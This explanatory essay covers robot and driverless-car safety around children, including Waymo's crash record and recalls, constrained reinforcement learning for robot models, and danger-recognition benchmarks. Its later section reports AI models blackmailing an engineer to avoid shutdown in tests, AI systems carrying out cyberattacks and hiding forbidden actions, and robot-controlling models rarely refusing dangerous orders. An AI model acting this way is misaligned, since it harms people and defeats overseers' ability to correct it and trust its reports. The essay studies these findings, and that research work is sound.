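The internals of Waymo's driving system are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a collision penalty shaped its behaviour, how large any penalty was, or how much the cars rely on run-time checks. They therefore cannot attribute the cars' avoided injuries or failures to such a penalty. Waymo's record does show how the complete system, including its remote workers, performs around people it has never encountered.

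Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts crashes in which anyone was reported injured, whoever was at fault.

| Person hit | Injury crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's injury crashes | Reduction |
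|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

This works out to one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles, compared with one per 2.9 million for human drivers. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only seven crashes. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 84% to 97%.

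Waymo estimates the human figure from police-reported crashes in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raises the total because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 63, and the reduction would still be 89%. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day. An earlier peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, also found a statistically significant reduction in pedestrian injury crashes, over 56.7 million miles.

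Empty cars complicate comparisons of injuries, because about half of driverless crashes involve a car with nobody inside to be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap between driverless cars and human drivers in how often crashes injure someone. Empty cars cannot explain the pedestrian result in the same way, because pedestrians are outside the car.

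Researchers outside the company have also found fewer crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the cars had driven much less, their rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes of every kind. The researchers had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles. Most other operators publish no mileage, so nobody can calculate their rates.

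This is strong evidence that a driverless car can be much safer around pedestrians than the average human driver. It is weaker evidence about children, because Waymo's comparison gives one figure for pedestrians of all ages. Suppose a tenth of the 93 expected crashes would have injured a child. If all seven of Waymo's crashes had injured children, which is unlikely, its cars would have injured only about a quarter fewer children than human drivers, but the overall reduction would still be 93%.

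### A child in Santa Monica and a toddler in San Francisco

Driverless taxis have injured at least one child. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a crash near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car waiting in a queue, went between it and a large SUV just ahead, and crossed the road quickly. An empty Waymo car approaching in the opposite lane at 17 mph braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

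Waymo argues that the crash shows the benefit of its system. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026), the company says the car detected the girl immediately and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. Using a model, Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

That comparison covers what happened once the girl appeared, but NHTSA (2026) is also investigating whether the car was cautious enough beforehand. It was the school's drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The limit on that stretch was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet away.

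By a rough calculation, the car would have stopped before it reached her if it had been travelling at 15 mph instead of 17. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over every metre. On Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, so the square of its speed fell by 253, from 289 to 36. A car that began braking at the same spot at 15 mph would have had to lose only 225. This assumes the same braking force and ignores reaction time, but a slower car would also travel less far before its brakes took effect.

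A braking formula that includes only visible people would allow 17 mph until the girl appeared. To do better, it would have to account for a child running out from behind any vehicle, at least near a school. The car would then be slower on every street with parked cars, including the many where no child is hidden.

Near misses are harder to judge. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) describes an incident in San Francisco, reported on 1 September 2026, in which a two-year-old girl fell while crossing the road with her father just as a Waymo car began to move away from a stop sign. Her father pushed her stroller between her and the car without waiting to see whether it would stop, and the car stopped about 13 feet away. He said that his daughter "could have very easily been killed", but also that the car appeared to have detected them and had displayed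 a signal that it was yielding.

Waymo says the car had detected both of them and stopped before he moved the stroller in front of it. In both accounts, the car stopped well short of the child, but they differ on whether it would have done so if her father had not intervened. Waymo's account is plausible because a car that has just pulled away can usually stop within a few feet, but only the recordings could show the order of events.

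### School buses and a fix that may not have worked

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may cross in front of it. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past. Waymo explained the cause in a filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no problems with school buses until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the feature moved the car on, overriding the rule that protects the bus's passengers.

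By mid-November, Waymo had received 12 citations for this. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. The update stops the cars from prioritizing the bus's progress over staying still. Waymo reported no collisions and noted that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. But a bus may hide a child walking out from in front of it until the car is too close to brake in time.

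In December, Waymo said it believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after the update. The district eventually documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and five other vehicles passed the same bus in the January incident.

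On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix had worked. NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after the update. The update therefore did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while NHTSA's investigation continued for almost a year afterwards. Comparing the two periods would require knowing how often the cars met a stopped bus in each. The query is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

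Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars for two other faults, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. A shield could in principle enforce rules about buses, closed lanes and police signals, but only if the car recognises the bus's lights, the closure or the officer's gesture.

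### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robot has a probability p of harming someone in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without harming anyone is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. If p were any higher, a clean record would be less likely than that. Solving the equation gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

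because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good once n reaches about 30.

| Trials without harm | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The ten successful trials of the safety filter are therefore compatible with a collision rate of about one in four. To show that the delivery robot hits fewer than one child in 10,000 encounters, its makers would need 30,000 encounters with children without a collision. If children make up 2% of the people it passes, that means about 1.5 million encounters in total.

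Measuring how often very rare harms occur requires an enormous record. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on driverless cars between July 2021 and December 2024. If we treat each of Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles in that period as a trial, the upper bound on the rate is one fatal crash per 17 million miles. Waymo says it has still not driven far enough to test whether its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

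The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and that future conditions will resemble those in the trials. A thousand passes by the same worker in the same aisle are much less informative than passes by a thousand different people. A million encounters with adults in the warehouse do not bound the rate for children, because none of those trials involved a child.

Software updates can also change the conditions. NHTSA notes that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025. The release that made cars drive past school buses came a month later. Miles driven before that release are still useful evidence, but they could not have revealed a fault it introduced.

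A run-time check can make testing easier, because engineers can test its assumptions separately without waiting for collisions. They can measure the robot's braking on wet leaves and record how far away it first detects a child-sized dummy. If it detected the dummy early enough in all 300 independent approaches, the upper bound on the rate of late detection would be 1%. That bound would apply only to that dummy in that clothing and light.

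## Robots built on pretrained language and vision models

The delivery robot's makers could start with a *pretrained* neural network, which has already learned from a huge collection of photographs and text. Such a network can usually distinguish a child from a trolley before the robot's training begins, and it has processed many descriptions of how people get hurt. The robot might then learn to associate a penalty for hitting workers with a broad concept of a person, which would include children.

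The network also has a concept of a bright vest, though, so the warehouse still doesn't determine which rule the robot learns. As a much simplified model, suppose the robot brakes when the score

s = w₁ × person + w₂ × vest

reaches 1. Here "person" and "vest" are the strengths of two signals in the pretrained network, and training adjusts only the weights w₁ and w₂, which start at zero. Each update for a worker in a vest raises each weight in proportion to the strength of its signal. If both signals have strength 1, training reaches the threshold when both weights are 0.5. A child without a vest then scores 0.5, and the robot doesn't brake.

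The child scores 0.9 if the person signal is three times as strong as the vest signal, and 0.1 if the vest signal is three times as strong as the person signal. Pretraining therefore helps most when the network responds more strongly to people than to what they wear, and as strongly to a child as to an adult. A few training scenes with people in ordinary clothes would still help, because they raise only w₁.

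### A comic strip as a source of reward

A pretrained model can also supply the penalty itself. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, tried an early form of this idea. They used a language model that Frazier and others had trained further, in earlier work, on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. Given a sentence describing an action, the model returns two numbers, its confidence that the action is acceptable (L₊) and its confidence that it isn't (L₋). In one version, the agent's reward was

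R = R_task × (L₊ − L₋).

The agents acted in three small worlds described in text. In one, a superhero had to stop a bank robbery, and the quickest way was to beat an informant and shoot the robbers. An ordinary agent learned to do this. Agents with the comic-strip model in their reward almost always took the longer, peaceful route, even though the comic strip had no superheroes or bank robberies. This is a small example of a reward that covers cases nobody listed.

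In another environment, a post office clerk earned reward for stamping forms, and helping customers left fewer chances to earn it. Agents trained with the formula hardly ever helped, because helping earns no task reward and the formula multiplies that zero by the model's approval score. The formula would be worse for the delivery robot, which receives −1 per step. If the model scored hitting a child at −2, the robot would receive a reward of +2. Al Nahian and colleagues also tried using the model to re-rank the agent's possible actions at each step. That agent helped customers far more often, but earned only about 40% of the highest task score.

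The model's judgements were also unreliable. On average, it rated "go south" as less acceptable than beating the informant, and shooting the robbers as slightly more acceptable than not. Each action had three written descriptions, and with one set the agent mixed violent and peaceful actions. Current models understand text far better, but a reward that comes from a model still contains that model's mistakes.

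### From images and instructions to movements

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the parcel by the door", and produces a robot's movements. According to *VLSA* (2025), the model encodes the image and the words as numbers, combines them, and decodes the result into actions. Developers often build these models on pretrained ones and train them on large collections of recorded robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces a recent example from Google DeepMind.

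Recorded movements show a robot how to do a task, but they may contain few accidents or near misses. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore added a second stage of training with constrained reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the penalty to keep the average cost below a limit. They started from SPOC, a model that had learned by imitating examples in simulated homes. Its tasks were to find an object, pick one up, or do both in turn.

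The program added 1 to the cost when the robot did any of the following:

- got stuck or kept colliding in a tight corner
- hit an obstacle that it had seen earlier but that was now out of view
- damaged fragile things near the object it was handling
- knocked down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touched dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

None of these hazards is a person, although a robot that doesn't knock knives off tables is also safer around a toddler. The scenes came from 150,000 computer-generated homes and a library of 800,000 objects. Zhang and colleagues set the cost limit for each task at 20% of the level reached by a model trained only for task success.

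The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the average cost per attempt.

| Training after imitation | Find an object | Pick one up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| Fixed penalty for each cost | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

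SafeVLA reduced the total cost across the three tasks by 84% compared with training on the task reward alone, without reducing success. The fixed penalty made the robot worse at two tasks and no safer at the third. The researchers also tried several other fixed penalties on one task, and none that kept the cost within the limit matched the self-adjusting penalty's success rate.

### How far SafeVLA's caution carried over

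Zhang and colleagues then changed the colours, the lighting or the materials in the scenes, or all three at once. They conclude that the robot largely kept its safe behaviour, and its costs did stay far below those of the model trained only on the task reward. But its own average cost rose by 59% when finding objects and more than doubled when picking them up. When finding objects, the robot stayed within the limit of about 2.3 in ordinary scenes, with a cost of 1.9, but exceeded it under all four kinds of change, with costs between 2.5 and 3.2.

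New colours raised the cost more than either of the other two single changes in every task. In the pick-up task, they raised it nearly fivefold, from 0.37 to 1.82. This suggests that a pretrained robot won't necessarily ignore the colour of a vest, though it doesn't show that the robot had learned a rule about colour.

The robot did better when the researchers gave it unfamiliar instructions and goals it could not reach. It explored cautiously for a while and then often stopped, with an average cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the model trained only on the task reward, which kept bumping into things. A robot that becomes confused on a street should also move cautiously and then stop, as long as it doesn't stop in the road.

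To test how much the training scenes mattered, Zhang and colleagues gave the same starting model the same constrained training in simple one-room homes without the special hazards. Its cost for finding objects was 5.0 instead of 1.9, slightly worse than with a fixed penalty in the full set of homes, and its success rate fell to 64.5%. Some of the decline may have come from the model having to search several rooms after training in one. Even so, its earlier training did not make up for the hazards missing from its safety training.

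This is weaker evidence about models pretrained on much of the internet, because SPOC learned to act only from simulated data and so may represent injury and danger far less fully. The researchers also ran the pick-up task on a real robot and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. But separate software first converted its camera images into object positions, so the trial is little evidence of how the model would interpret an unfamiliar scene.

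### Newer training methods

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue that methods like SafeVLA's leave some violations in place or make the robot too cautious, because they trade reward against average cost. Their method learns to estimate whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Training optimizes for task reward while the robot can, and only for recovery when it is near an unsafe state. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the total safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

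ShieldVLA gets its safety scores from a vision-language model that grades images against a written rubric, so nobody has to label each cost by hand. This could help with harms that have no specific penalty. For example, the model might give a low score to an image of a parcel left on a wheelchair ramp, even if the designers had never thought of ramps. However, a safety cost that combines many kinds of hazard doesn't measure how a robot treats people in particular, let alone people missing from its training.

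*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a model inside a learned video simulator, which predicts what the camera will see after each action and how likely a collision is. This lets the robot learn about accidents without having them. For the delivery robot, a video simulator trained on street footage might be able to generate children, which the warehouse program could not. The simulator's predictions of how children move would still need to be checked against real children.

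### Whether models recognise physical danger

A grader like ShieldVLA's is useful only if it can recognise danger. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests this ability. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to test *semantic safety*, which means respecting the many common-sense limits that nobody could list in full, such as not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

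Many of the questions are based on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. For others, one model suggested a dangerous change to an ordinary photograph, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and another model drew it. In one example, a young child is watching a recycling robot, and the model being tested has to decide whether an instruction to ignore the child and crush the rubbish is undesirable.

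The researchers also gave models written rules, which they call a constitution. With the best rules, a model agreed with human judgements in 84.3% of cases, more often than with no rules or with rules that people had written. The delivery robot's −100 penalty is used only in training, but a written rule can be part of the model's input after deployment. Anyone can read the rule, and a designer who realises that it leaves out children can add them without retraining the model.

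The current version, ASIMOV-2.0, has harder questions. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested the leading models of September 2025 on it in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*. In one scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to identify the most likely injury and its severity, then determine whether a proposed action would reduce the risk.

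| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury, from text | 92.3% correct on average for the three best models |
| Judge what an action does to the risk | At most 74% correct |
| Judge how severe an injury is likely after the action | At most 66% correct |
| Point only to objects the robot can safely handle | 38.6% to 75% of answers broke the rule |

The models were therefore better at naming a danger than at judging what to do about it. They were also less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, by 40 points for GPT-5 and 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1. Smaller and faster models generally did worse than large ones, which matters because a robot may need a small model to react in time.

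The models also had to pick the last moment in each video at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, which is how long the delivery robot needs to brake to a stop from 1.5 metres per second. If the robot started braking that late, it would still be travelling at full speed when it should have stopped.

### From a correct judgement to a safe movement

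These models are more than a year old, and newer ones are much stronger in general. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that tests both understanding of hazards and safe decisions. Its best reference model, Claude Opus 5.5, still got the complete decision right in only 56.1% of single scenes and 61.5% of longer sequences. These scores don't separate hazards the model missed from those it recognised but handled badly. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) argues for testing recognition and handling separately and finds ASIMOV-2.0 too general for household robots.

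How to repair a robot that endangers a child depends on why it failed. A delivery robot that doesn't recognise that a child may run after a ball needs better knowledge of children. If it recognises the danger but keeps driving, the fault is in the link between that knowledge and its movements. Demonstrations recorded in a warehouse would do little to fix this, because none of them shows how to move when a child is near.

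In September 2026, the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test of what models do when they control real machinery. According to *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026), the researchers let three AI systems operate a pair of robot arms and repeatedly told them to do five dangerous tasks. In 300 trials, the systems explicitly refused only 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one system on one task. If the trials were evenly divided among the systems and tasks, that system refused that task every time.

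These results concern orders to do something dangerous, whereas nobody mentioned the danger to the child on the pavement. A system that doesn't refuse may also fail at the task, so the number of refusals doesn't measure harm. Still, two of the three systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, are among the most capable models and can surely describe why stabbing is dangerous, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain most of the failures to refuse.

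Google DeepMind has since released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests whether people can trick a robot's model into unsafe behaviour. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that the company's own model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of such attempts. The two tests used different models and requests, so their results don't contradict each other. However, a robot that resists almost all such attempts could still brake too late to avoid hitting a child.

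### Training on cases and training on reasons

Language models provide the most direct evidence about how far training against a harm carries over when the learner already has the relevant concepts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older models from the AI company Anthropic that sometimes did serious wrong to reach a goal in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, and it had worked well enough there, but not when the models could act by using software tools. A robot would have a similar problem if it answered questions about children sensibly but then drove into a child.

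The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in situations that closely resembled the tests. Its rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they then used examples in which the model also explained its decision in terms of ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

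Another set of examples worked as well, though it was 28 times smaller than the largest set of test-like examples. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. The model never had to act or use a tool in the examples, yet training on them reduced its own misbehaviour on the tests to about zero. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. Training on refusals alone improved results on the tests but not on such audits, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have overestimated how safe the model had become.

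For the delivery robot, this suggests that a thousand more scenes of stopping for workers may help less than training that connects stopping with the reasons for it, for instance that a moving robot can injure anyone it hits and that a small child may not notice the robot. A penalty of −100 marks one event as bad, but the network has to infer why.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the model's answers in the advice set had also gone through a final rewrite to match Anthropic's written principles. Without that rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, so advice of ordinary quality barely helped. Some of the models' safety training used conversations in which a user makes a harmful request. Making these conversations more varied, by adding descriptions of tools and a wider range of background instructions, also improved the results, even though the model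 never needed the tools. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain why some of their methods work. Most of their experiments used written examples rather than rewards, but they report similar effects with the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

What a model learns before safety training also affects how that training changes it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, then on identical examples of good behaviour. Models trained on different documents ended up with different values. If this is also true of robots, two robots trained with the same penalties in the same warehouse could treat children differently because their networks had learned different things from text. Designers could use this effect by adding training documents about who needs protecting and why.

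Jindal and colleagues obtained a related result with physical rules. They trained models on written reasoning about what a particular robot can safely lift or grip, and these models then followed such rules better than any of the leading models. The models improved on the kind of question they had been trained for, so the result is only weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar dangers.

Anthropic's researchers are cautious about how far such training reaches. Kutasov and colleagues can't rule out that a model would still act harmfully in situations their tests missed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These models have learned far more about harm from text than any robot will learn from a warehouse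 simulator, but having the concept evidently doesn't ensure that a model applies it everywhere.

A version of SafeVLA's experiment could test the delivery robot's case directly. Researchers could put adults in vests in the simulated homes, penalise the robot for hitting them, and then test it among children in ordinary clothes. They would need to train two robots this way, one from a pretrained network and one from random weights, and make sure both avoided the adults equally well. Any difference in how often they hit the children would show how much pretraining contributed.
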